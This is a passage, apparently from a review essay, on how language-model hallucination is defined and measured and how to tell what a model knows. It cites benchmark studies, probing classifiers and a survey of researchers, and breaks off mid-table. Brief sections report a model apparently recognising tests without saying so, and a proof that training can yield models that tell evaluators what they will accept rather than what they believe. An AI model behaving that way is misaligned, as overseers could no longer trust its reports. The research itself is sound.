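Some researchers have searched training text for the source of particular errors. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models to prompts for nine tasks, including writing programs, summarizing articles and citing research. It defines hallucination as a claim that conflicts with established knowledge or with the context provided. Liu and colleagues point out that the paper identifies errors by an external notion of truth. *HALoGEN* uses the training data only afterwards, to sort the errors into three types. Bang and colleagues would not count all of these errors as hallucinations.

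| Type in HALoGEN | What the training data contain | Hallucination under the HalluLens definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | Yes, unless the data also contain the false claim |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact that the model takes out of context | No for an incorrect fact, unclear for one out of context |
| C | Neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one | Yes |

An error can be both type A and type B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of training data that contain both accurate news reports of Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that place it in Kenya.

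Ravichander and colleagues traced errors in three of the tasks that come without a source document, and the results differed by task. In the first, they asked models to write Python programs and looked for packages (ready-made pieces of software) that the programs tried to load but that are missing from Python's public index. Many of these packages' names occur in training text. For a model called OLMo, 28 of 73 missing packages (38%) appeared in its own training data. For Llama 3 70B, 21 of 29 (72%) appeared in C4, a public collection of web text.

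These look like type B errors, but a matching name is weak evidence that the text supports the claim. Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents and found packages that existed only inside one project, packages no longer in use, and names of parts of other packages. Some of the names, such as "yourapp", look like placeholders for a programmer to replace. A document that loads a private package is correct in its own setting, but it doesn't show that anyone else can download the package. It is therefore unclear whether a model that copies the line has support from its training data in the sense that Bang and colleagues require.

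In the second task, models named the wrong college for a United States senator. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases and found that when the Llama models got the college wrong, C4 commonly contained the correct one, so these are mostly type A errors.

In the third, the prompts asked about famous meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died before Nietzsche was born. Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so type B errors were rare and the models had probably not copied the meetings from anywhere. Ravichander and colleagues classed a case as type A if the data gave the birth and death dates of both people. This is a loose use of the category, because the data need not include a statement that the two never met, and the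 model would have to work that out from the dates.

The study supports Bang and colleagues' view that wrong answers have several sources and no single remedy will remove them all. But this is also a reason not to treat all the errors that remain under their definition as one kind. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that looking facts up helps with obscure information unless the searchable collection lacks the fact, in which case a model may do better to express uncertainty. They caution that they traced where facts appear but did not test whether a particular document caused an error.

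### Myths that the model repeats

Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is controversial. By their definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is wrong but is not hallucinating.

This matters for TruthfulQA, a 2022 test whose questions often invite a false answer that people commonly believe. Surveys and researchers often use it to measure hallucination. Bang and colleagues argue that it measures factuality instead, because many of the errors it detects come from human falsehoods in the training text and some of its questions have answers that change over time.

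Bang and colleagues also argue that TruthfulQA measures factuality badly. In its most common form, the test gives a model several options and treats the one with the highest total log probability as the model's answer. The researchers examined the results of Llama 3.1 405B and judged that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, might have been factually correct. Part of the problem is that a model can assign a higher probability to an option because of its tone. The answer key also has errors. It lists recreational cannabis as illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue while Thailand had decriminalized it, and the question doesn't mention recreational use. For some questions, the key accepts "I have no comment" as correct.

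These faults are a good reason to distrust TruthfulQA scores, but they don't affect whether a repeated myth is a hallucination, because the same question would arise with a better test and a flawless answer key. Two points support Bang and colleagues' answer. A model that repeats a myth has not made anything up, and teaching it to abstain when uncertain would not help if it has learned the myth thoroughly.

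The problem with this rule is that any supporting text is enough. If a model trained on the data in the Obama example answers "Kenya", the answer is not a hallucination under the rule because a conspiracy website supports it, however many accurate reports the data also contain. Since web text includes almost every common falsehood somewhere, the rule exempts a large share of the false statements that people worry about. That share would grow with the size of the training data, and a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by adding false text. Requiring most of the relevant text to support an answer would avoid this, but someone would then have to find that text and decide how much weight to give each document.

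A reply can also repeat a myth and support it with a paper that doesn't exist. Under the rule, only the made-up paper is a hallucination, but someone deciding how far to trust the reply would care about both. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for references supporting false claims, including 817 based on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of all these prompts, and on average a third of the titles in those replies were missing from Semantic Scholar, a large index of research papers.

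### Who can check the training data?

Bang and colleagues argue that a standard for factuality can be hard to define and controversial, whereas hallucination is judged against the model's own training data and input. This is an advantage in principle, because whether a sentence occurs in the training data has a definite answer even when historians disagree about whether the sentence is true.

In practice, however, facts about the world are usually easier to check, because most developers do not disclose their training data. Of the eight models in the package study, only OLMo had public training data. Ravichander and colleagues had to use two public collections as possible sources, C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A made-up claim that is missing from C4 may still appear in text that Meta used but did not publish. A search for exact statements can also miss a fact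 that the data only imply, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge.

Outsiders can therefore apply the standard with confidence only in special cases. They can invent names, as NonExistentRefusal does, ask about events later than the training data, or study one of the few models with open training data. For an ordinary question, such as when a minor chemist was born, they can check whether the answer is true but usually not whether the training data support it.

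### Text that the model saw but did not learn

The training data show what a model could have learned, but the model may have learned much less. The Llama models misstated senators' colleges even though web text of the kind they trained on commonly gives the right ones. *NanoKnow* found the same gap in small models whose training data are public.

A small model cannot retain everything on Wikipedia, and if it has not retained a fact, the honest reply is that it doesn't know. Bang and colleagues overlook this when they call every refusal on PreciseWikiQA a "false refusal". They reason that an ideal model should answer because it has trained on Wikipedia, which contains the answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the questions, and it had probably not retained the answers to some of them. Llama and Claude models refused more often on the most obscure topics, as one would expect if many refusals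 reflect gaps in what they learned. To find out how many do, testers would need to establish what each model had learned, either by asking further questions or by examining its internal workings.

The training-data standard and a standard based on the model's knowledge can therefore classify the same answer differently. A wrong answer about where a senator went to college conflicts with the training data whether the model stored the right college and misstated it or never retained it. Bang and colleagues attribute errors on facts in the training data to "modeling errors", a label that covers both cases.

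### Verdicts on the six answers

The table applies the HalluLens definition to the six answers and shows how PreciseWikiQA would probably mark them if its answer key gave Tolvery's birth year as 1868.

| Answer | Hallucination by definition? | Probable mark on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No information, makes up "1874" | Yes | Hallucination |
| 2. Gives 1868 to other wordings, now "1874" | Yes, unless some training text gives 1874 | Hallucination |
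| 3. No information, makes up "1868" | Yes if the training data lack the year, no if they contain it | Correct |
| 4. Repeats "1874" from a faulty reference work | No | Hallucination |
| 5. "Perhaps 1874, but I am guessing" | Unclear | Refusal or hallucination |
| 6. Told to give wrong dates, answers "1874" | Yes | Hallucination |

The definition and the test give different results for answer 4, because the test doesn't take the faulty reference work into account. They can also give different results for answer 3. A model may have no usable information about Tolvery because its training data never mention her or because it failed to retain the information they contain. If the data never mention her, "1868" has no support and is a hallucination under the definition, although the test would mark it correct. If the data do give 1868, the same lucky guess is consistent with them and is not a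 hallucination, even though the model made it up in both cases.

It is unclear how to classify answer 5 because Bang and colleagues give no rule for a guess that comes with a warning. In their test, a reply counts as a refusal if the model abstains because of uncertainty, but answer 5 expresses uncertainty and still gives a year.

In answer 6, either year would be a hallucination, as it would be under Jiang and colleagues' categories. Bang and colleagues note that inventing things can be desirable, as in fiction, which suggests they would not always consider such a hallucination a fault.

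Judged against the training data, answers 1 and 2 get the same verdict unless some training text gives the wrong year. The model in answer 2 can produce "1868" when the user words the question differently, but the definition doesn't depend on this. A definition that separates the two answers has to refer to what the model retained from its training.

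## What does it mean for a model to know an answer, and can that be measured?

A definition of hallucination that treats answers 1 and 2 differently needs a rule for deciding whether a model knows Tolvery's birth year. Philosophers have long argued about what it takes for a person to know something. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions from philosophy to language models and asked how researchers could test each one.

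### Five definitions of knowledge

The definition closest to existing tests treats knowledge as true belief. A model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it. Fierro and colleagues mean confidence relative to the alternatives, because a model assigns a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. A model that believes Tolvery was born in 1868 must have more confidence in 1868 than in other years. The belief must also be true, so the model in answer 4, which learned 1874 from a faulty reference work, believes she was born in 1874 but does not know her birth year.

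High confidence alone is weak evidence that an answer is true. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) prompted two older OpenAI models to rate their confidence in their answers. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged about 92% on both quiz questions and school mathematics problems, but it got 94% of the quiz questions right and only 24% of the mathematics problems. They also estimated confidence from the probabilities of the model's words and from repeated answers, and the three measures did not always change in the same way in response to new evidence. Whether a model "believes" something can therefore depend on how confidence is measured.

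Fierro and colleagues take the true-belief definition from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who adds that a belief cannot be held in isolation from other beliefs. In their version, the model must also believe everything that follows logically from the statement and nothing that contradicts it. The table gives this definition and the other four.

| Definition of knowledge | What it requires of the model | Can testers check it? |
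|---|---|---|
| True belief | High confidence in a true statement and all its consequences, and no belief that contradicts it | Only for a sample of the consequences |
| Justified true belief | High confidence in a true statement, with a justification such as sound reasoning or a training text | Partly, but researchers disagree about which justifications count |
| Intellectual virtue | A true belief that the model reached only by aiming at the truth | Not yet |
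| Useful prediction | Probable knowledge of the statement and of its relevant consequences | Yes, once testers choose what is relevant |
| Knowledge as a basic concept | The statement is in the model's store of knowledge | No, because nobody has found such a store |

The last definition can be read to mean that a model knows whatever it outputs. The model would then know that Tolvery was born in 1874, so Fierro and colleagues recommend using other definitions.

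Most tests of what models know use a loose form of the true-belief definition, crediting a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues object that a model may complete this sentence with "Berlin" and a reworded version with "Hamburg".

They tested some of the definitions on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that they are mammals. It does know this under the useful-prediction definition, because most mammals don't lay eggs and the contradiction seldom leads to a mistake. It also passes the justification test, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals despite some unusual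 features.

The true-belief definition seems too strict here. Many people who know what a platypus is would say that mammals don't lay eggs, because they would take the question to be about mammals in general. Checking a few consequences is still useful. For example, a model that knows Tolvery's birth year should be able to say that she turned 32 in 1900.

Sartwell's true-belief definition excludes lucky guesses because he doesn't count a guess as a belief, and Robert Nozick's justification definition excludes them because a guess has no justification. In answer 3, the model gives the right year but doesn't know it under either definition.

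Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not currently know anything and 11% said that they do. Of the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Most philosophers (62%) and computer scientists (57%) agreed with the intellectual-virtue definition, although nobody yet has a way to test it.

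### The argument that models know nothing

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) argues for the sceptical view on philosophical grounds. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, for example that Paris is the capital of France. Mácha argues that language models represent words and the relations between them but have no adequate representation of propositions, so truth cannot guide what they generate.

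Mácha sets three conditions for representing a proposition. The representation must have a definite truth value or probability, it must be possible to find and change it separately from others, and something must link it to a checkable fact. The main evidence, which concerns the second condition, includes an experiment Mácha cites in which researchers corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. The correction made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes that a model has no dedicated place for a fact, so changing one fact distorts others.

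The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of those beliefs are true and consistent by our own standards. Mácha argues that models hallucinate too pervasively to meet this condition. If so, the distinction between answers 1 and 2 is mistaken, because the model doesn't know the year in either case. Mácha objects to the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that "the model knows the truth and is merely misperceiving it".

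Neither argument establishes that models know nothing. The experiment on capitals shows that the facts a model stores are entangled, but a model can store a fact even if nobody can edit it without side effects. Mácha accepts that models represent individual propositions, spread across many vectors (lists of numbers), and that researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity associated with truth. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a representation must be separate from others to count as knowledge.

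The argument from Davidson depends on how often models are wrong, and GPT-4o's score of 94% on quiz questions does not look like pervasive error. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly notes that people also give many wrong answers and that models are consistently right about many things. Mácha replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify, whereas a model produces true and false statements by the same statistical process. But that process could draw on stored facts in some cases and not in others, and experiments can investigate whether it does.

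### Scoring candidate answers from the inside

While a model processes a question and a possible answer, it computes lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. If the classifier works on new questions, the hidden states contain information that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

That information need not be knowledge of the fact. A model might represent that "1874" is doubtful without having any information that favours 1868. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore tested whether a model could rank the correct answers to a question above the wrong ones. Suppose that *A* is the set of correct answers to a question *q*, including different ways of writing them, *W* is the set of plausible wrong answers, and *S* is some way of scoring an answer. The model's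 knowledge of the answer is then

*K*(*q*) = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *w*)) / (|*A*| · |*W*|),

where each pair consists of a correct answer *a* and a wrong answer *w*. The full definition averages *K* over all wordings of the question. A model knows the fact perfectly if *K* is 1 for every wording.

How much a model appears to know depends on how its answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words. They tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

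The researchers tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, and used another language model to judge which were correct. They added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the classifier on separate questions so that it could not learn the tested facts itself.

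One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer was higher for the correct one in three pairs, the "True" score in five, and the classifier's score in all eight. The classifier gave its highest score to "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never produced in 1,000 samples.

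The classifier found more knowledge than any external score for every model and every type of question. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Llama's gap was small because its "True" score did nearly as well as the classifier, so testers could recover most of this knowledge by asking Llama to check an answer.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the researchers then added the correct answer and the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. A wrong answer to one of these questions counts as an error from ignorance if knowledge is measured by the model's output, even though the model has perfect knowledge by the classifier's measure. A definition of hallucination that depends on what the model knows has to specify which of these measures applies.

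The result is strong evidence that hidden states carry information about particular facts, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no grasp of truth. But "perfect knowledge" may be too strong a term, because ranking the right answer first is closer to recognizing it on a list than to recalling it. The classifier's scores for the Volvo question were also low and close together, with 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group", so the ranking was perfect even though one correct answer barely beat a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question to save computing time, and the models might have produced some of the missing answers if the questions had been worded differently.

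### Turning internal activity into text

A classifier can only score the answers it is given, but other tools are meant to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a text description, and the other is used to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that this requires the description to contain real information about the numbers.

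Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to look for problems. It pointed to cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Confirmation matters because the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and a description can be plausible but wrong.

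In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect a model's internal activity had become more urgent, because problems may become harder to catch by reading what models write. The aim is to detect unwanted behaviour, not to find out whether a model knows a fact such as a birth year. Anyone who used a text description of that activity to decide whether a model knew a particular answer would also need to confirm the result another way.

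### Training a model to report what it knows

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee that a model will report its beliefs honestly. Developers who use these methods therefore can't be sure of learning what a model believes just by asking it. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the model's own picture of the world. A football referee who calls a player offside because he trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful.

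In one of their examples, developers train a model to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose every label in training is right. The model may learn to report whether the code is correct, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both produce the same answers in training, so the feedback cannot reward one over the other. Their answers differ later, when the model sees code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

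Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this problem for "robustly capable" models, meaning models that earn the highest possible expected reward in every training situation.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model will predict the evaluator's verdicts instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator.

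The second result assumes that the training method does not favor some robustly capable models over others. Both results assume that feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, which includes the model's answers but not its beliefs. The proofs also assume that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, that the model is not mistaken about what it observes, and that each question is about the value of one variable.

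The title is therefore broader than the theorems. If the evaluator is perfect during training, an honest model remains possible, but the developers can't be certain of getting one. The second result doesn't cover a method that favours honest models for some other reason. Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback based on a model's internal workings, but they don't show that it would work.

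The theorems matter little for the question about Tolvery, because a tester with a record of her birth can check the answer. They matter more for questions that no tester can answer. A model's report on such a question may be only what an evaluator would have accepted, so it isn't reliable evidence of what the model knows.

### Counting correct answers

When testers have an answer key, they can ask a question many times and count the correct answers, without access to the model's internal workings. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* to sort questions into four categories. They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

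They then trained the model further on a natural mix of questions from all four categories and tested it on questions not used in that training. The last column shows its accuracy when they stopped training early to avoid overfitting.

| Category | Most probable answers | Random samples | Share of questions | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any result | 24% | 98.0% |
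| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any result | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | 1.8% |

The categories predict later performance well, so they measure something real. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues count the first three together as "Known", reasoning that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. But the accuracy figures suggest that WeaklyKnown questions are much closer to Unknown than to HighlyKnown.

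The method also has two limitations. The ten prompts vary the examples but not the wording of the question, so they could miss a case like answer 2, in which the model's answer depends on the wording. And the Unknown category covers both models with no information and models that have learned something false. The models in answers 1 and 4 could both be put in that category, although only the model in answer 4 has a settled belief.

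*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025), which studies how to add facts to a model, instead sorts questions into only three groups, according to whether the model answers them correctly always, sometimes or never. A question that the model answers correctly in one prompt out of ten therefore falls into the same group as one it answers correctly in nine.

Suppose testers ask for Tolvery's birth year six times. The table shows how three common rules would label the results.

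| Correct answers | "Any correct" rule | "All correct" rule | "Extremes only" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2 of 6 | Known | Not known | Left out |
| 6 of 6 | Known | Known | Known |

If the model got two of the six right, the classification of its four wrong answers depends only on the rule. They are errors despite knowledge under the "any correct" rule and errors from ignorance under the "all correct" rule. The "extremes only" rule leaves them out of the results.

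The "all correct" rule also makes errors despite knowledge impossible by definition if the wrong answer under study is one of the six, because one wrong answer means the model doesn't count as knowing the fact. Researchers who use this rule to study such errors therefore have to test whether the model knows the fact under one set of conditions and look for errors under another.

Keeping only the extremes gives cleaner groups, but the results may not hold for the questions left out. The main text of *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) covers only HighlyKnown facts, which make up 46.6% of its questions. Ordinary further training reduced accuracy on these facts by roughly 13 percentage points, to about 80%. The study's additional results show substantially more forgetting for MaybeKnown facts, another 32.4% of the questions, so forgetting across both groups is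 worse than the main text suggests.

### How luck affects the labels

The "any correct" rule counts lucky guesses as knowledge, and more sampling makes this worse. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing right on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A model that knows nothing but has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each try gets at least one answer right in 65% of cases after 10 tries and in 96% after 30. Even with a 1% chance, it succeeds at least once in about 80% of cases after 160 tries, the number of random samples that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues took for each question.

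One of their examples may show this. They asked the model what work Scott McGrew does, and the correct answer was "journalist". The model's most probable answers included "film director" and "actor", and its random samples included "musician" and "journalist". They classified the fact as WeaklyKnown, which counts as Known. The answers look at least as much like guesses from common professions as like knowledge of McGrew's job.

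The "all correct" rule has the opposite problem, because it can count a fact as unknown when the model knows it. If a model knows the right year and gives it 90% of the time, it will answer correctly all ten times in only 35% of cases, and all thirty times in 4%. Asking more times therefore increases the number of facts that the "any correct" rule wrongly counts as known and the number that the "all correct" rule wrongly counts as unknown.

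These calculations assume that each guess is independent, but a model may settle on one guess and repeat it. If it has a 10% chance of settling on the right answer, it will pass both the "any correct" rule and the "all correct" rule in 10% of cases, however often testers ask. Consistently correct answers therefore don't prove that the model knows the answer.

A better rule would compare the number of correct answers with the number expected from guessing. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each try will get at least two of six answers right in about 11% of cases, so two successes are weak evidence that it knows the answer. If the chance is 2%, as it might be for a model picking at random from fifty plausible birth years, the figure falls to about 0.6%, and two successes are much stronger evidence. Testers can also choose questions that are hard to guess, as Gekhman and colleagues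 did for *Inside-Out*, or ask about related facts, such as Tolvery's age in a given year.

### What testers can apply to which models

For each of the six sample answers, the table compares what the model knows with what testers would probably find if they asked for the year repeatedly, in several wordings.

| Answer | Does the model know that the year is 1868? | Probable result of repeated questions |
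|---|---|---|
| 1. No information, makes up "1874" | No | Mostly wrong, occasionally right by luck |
| 2. Gives 1868 to other wordings, now "1874" | Yes, unless knowledge requires consistency | Right for other wordings, wrong for this one |
| 3. No information, makes up "1868" | No | The same as for answer 1, unless it repeats its guess |
| 4. Repeats "1874" from a faulty reference work | No, it believes a false year | Consistently wrong |
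| 5. "Perhaps 1874, but I am guessing" | The description does not say | Could be any of the above |
| 6. Told to give wrong dates, answers "1874" | Yes | Right once testers remove the instruction |

Repeated questioning works on any model that outsiders can use, including closed ones. It supports a definition on which a model knows an answer if it gives that answer, under stated conditions, more often than guessing would explain. Testers can also ask about a few relevant consequences of the answer, which brings the test close to the useful-prediction definition. These tests can establish that answers 2 and 6 come from models that know the year, but they can't establish ignorance as firmly, because a model that fails every test may still answer correctly if asked in a wording that nobody tried.

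Scores based on word probabilities work only for models whose probabilities are available. Classifiers trained on hidden states require access to the model's internals, so only developers and people who study open models can use them. Gekhman and colleagues demonstrated their method on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It needs many sampled and labelled answers for each question, so applying it to much larger models would take a lot of computation.

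The justification definition is only partly practical. Tracing a belief to the training text requires open training data, which few models have. Testers can ask any model to explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The intellectual-virtue definition requires researchers to tell recall from guessing inside the model, and the strict true-belief definition requires them to check every consequence of a statement. Neither of these two definitions is workable for classifying hallucinations in any current model.

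## Do errors from ignorance differ from errors despite knowledge?

Testers can sort a model's wrong answers into errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge by asking the same questions under other conditions. This distinction is useful only if the two groups also differ in some other way, such as how to correct them. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) introduced the experimental split in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* and argued that the two groups need different corrections. In their view, a model that lacks a fact should abstain or consult an outside source, while a better prompt or an adjustment to its internal computation may be enough for a model that has the fact.

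### Making a model get a known fact wrong

Simhi and colleagues tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected six answers to each question from each model: its most probable answer and five random samples. If all six were wrong, they counted the question as unknown to that model and the wrong answers as errors from ignorance. If all six were right, they counted the question as known. They left out the rest, about 5% of the questions.

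They then put the known questions to the model again, with one of four kinds of text in front:

- A "truthful" text tells the model to be accurate and to rely on facts.
- A "persona" text asks for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother who finds the questions very hard.
- The "Alice-Bob" text, which contains deliberate typing errors, describes a test on which Bob, the weaker of two students, only needs a pass.
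- A "snowballing" text gives three questions with wrong answers, such as "Berlin" for the capital of France.

A wrong answer to a known question counted as an error despite knowledge. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when the prompt was neutral, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful. Models made such errors on 4% to 24% of the known questions, depending on the model, the question set and the text of the prompt.

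The highest figures come from the snowballing text, which is a doubtful case. A model given three wrong answers in a row may continue the pattern, so its error resembles answer 6, where an instruction calls for wrong dates, more than answer 2, where only the wording changes. Without snowballing, the range is 4% to 14%. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), added ordinary requests that human raters judged neutral, and the same three models still got 4% to 11% of known questions wrong, so errors despite knowledge don't depend on strange prompts.

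Errors despite knowledge also differed between models. When Simhi and colleagues compared two models on questions whose answers both knew, the overlap between these errors was only 0.1 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Whether a question produces this kind of error therefore depends on the model, and testers have to label questions separately for each one.

To see whether the models represent the two kinds of error differently, the researchers trained classifiers on the models' hidden states to sort answers into errors from ignorance, errors despite knowledge and correct answers. The classifiers were right about half the time, or 60% to 70% of the time with snowballing, compared with 33% for guessing. This is modest evidence of an internal difference. Questions the models don't know the answer to are likely to be more obscure, so the classifiers may have partly detected obscure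 topics.

### Correcting the two kinds of error

Simhi and colleagues next tried a remedy that adds no facts. They put a sentence before the prompt telling the model to give "entirely factual and precise" answers, whatever problems the text might contain. For Gemma on TriviaQA with the truthful text, this corrected 17.2% of errors despite knowledge and 1.8% of errors from ignorance. Across all models, question sets and texts, it corrected 9% to 51% of errors despite knowledge and about 1% to 3% of errors from ignorance. They suggest that they had mislabelled the few errors from ignorance that it corrected.

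The gap is large, but how the researchers chose the errors explains part of it. Each error despite knowledge was included because one change of prompt had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so we would expect another change of prompt to turn some of them back. This is clearest with the truthful text. The researchers produced its ten versions by asking ChatGPT to paraphrase an instruction that was almost the same as the corrective sentence, so adding that sentence amounted to giving the model the same instruction twice in different words.

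A fairer test needs a remedy that does not resemble the procedure behind the labels. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it answers. They averaged the hidden states for a set of correct answers (*F*) and for a set of wrong ones (*H*), then shifted the state *E* for a new question in the direction of the correct answers:

*E*′ = *E* + α(*F* − *H*),

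where α sets the strength of the shift. The shift is the same for every question, so it contains no information about, say, the national animal of Greenland. If it leads to the right answer, that answer presumably came from the model. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance. The gap is narrower than with the corrective prompt, but it is better evidence that the two groups differ.

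### What hallucination researchers measure

Most research on hallucination does not separate errors by whether the model knows the correct answer. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models, all with "hallucination" in the title and presented at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

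None of these four categories covers definitions based on training data. *HalluLens*, which uses such a definition, appears in the audit under "any factual error". The percentages are therefore a rough guide to how researchers use "hallucination".

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about the proposed classification. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose knowledge availability, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as one of the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations, making it the most popular choice. The sample is small, and people who care about definitions may have been more willing to answer. Still, the survey suggests that many researchers would welcome this distinction and would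 treat both kinds of error as hallucination.

### Semantic illusions and confabulations

Kim and colleagues take their term for errors despite knowledge from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on ...", although they know that Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. The name fits errors caused by a misleading association in the question, but Kim and colleagues apply it to all errors despite knowledge.

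Their procedure starts from the model's response to the original prompt, *c*₀. If that response is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise, testers put the question to the model under a set of other conditions, *V*(*Q*), and give it one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
- Expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but expresses doubt or abstains under at least one condition.
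- Confabulation, if it gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt under every condition, including the original prompt.

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty.

The conditions combine 30 rewordings of the question with several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. One version of the test uses three instructions that ask only for a short answer. Another version adds a fourth, which tells the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

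Asking every question in 30 wordings takes a lot of computation, so the researchers checked how many they needed. Labels based on about ten wordings agreed with those based on all 30 at roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The labels also changed less than the answers did. Across settings, Llama gave the same text only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

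A rewording might also give away the answer. To check, the researchers measured how much each rewording changed the probability of the correct answer. The average change was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so hints probably don't explain why the model sometimes answered the semantic illusion questions correctly.

### Fourteen methods on two models

Kim and colleagues then used these labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They asked the methods' original developers to run the experiments, which used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

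Methods based on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the errors despite knowledge that they flagged, but only 3.9% of the errors from ignorance. The second figure had a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points across methods, so a few methods probably account for most of it.

Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of errors from ignorance, more than other methods did, but they corrected an even larger share of errors despite knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often did not contain the fact the model lacked.

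The two kinds of error differed less in how easy they were to detect. With the answer-only instructions, the uncertainty-based methods missed 34.2% of errors from ignorance and 35.6% of errors despite knowledge, and the results for individual methods varied far more than that. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of a difference in remedies than in detection.

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" had a dramatic effect on the labels:

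| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
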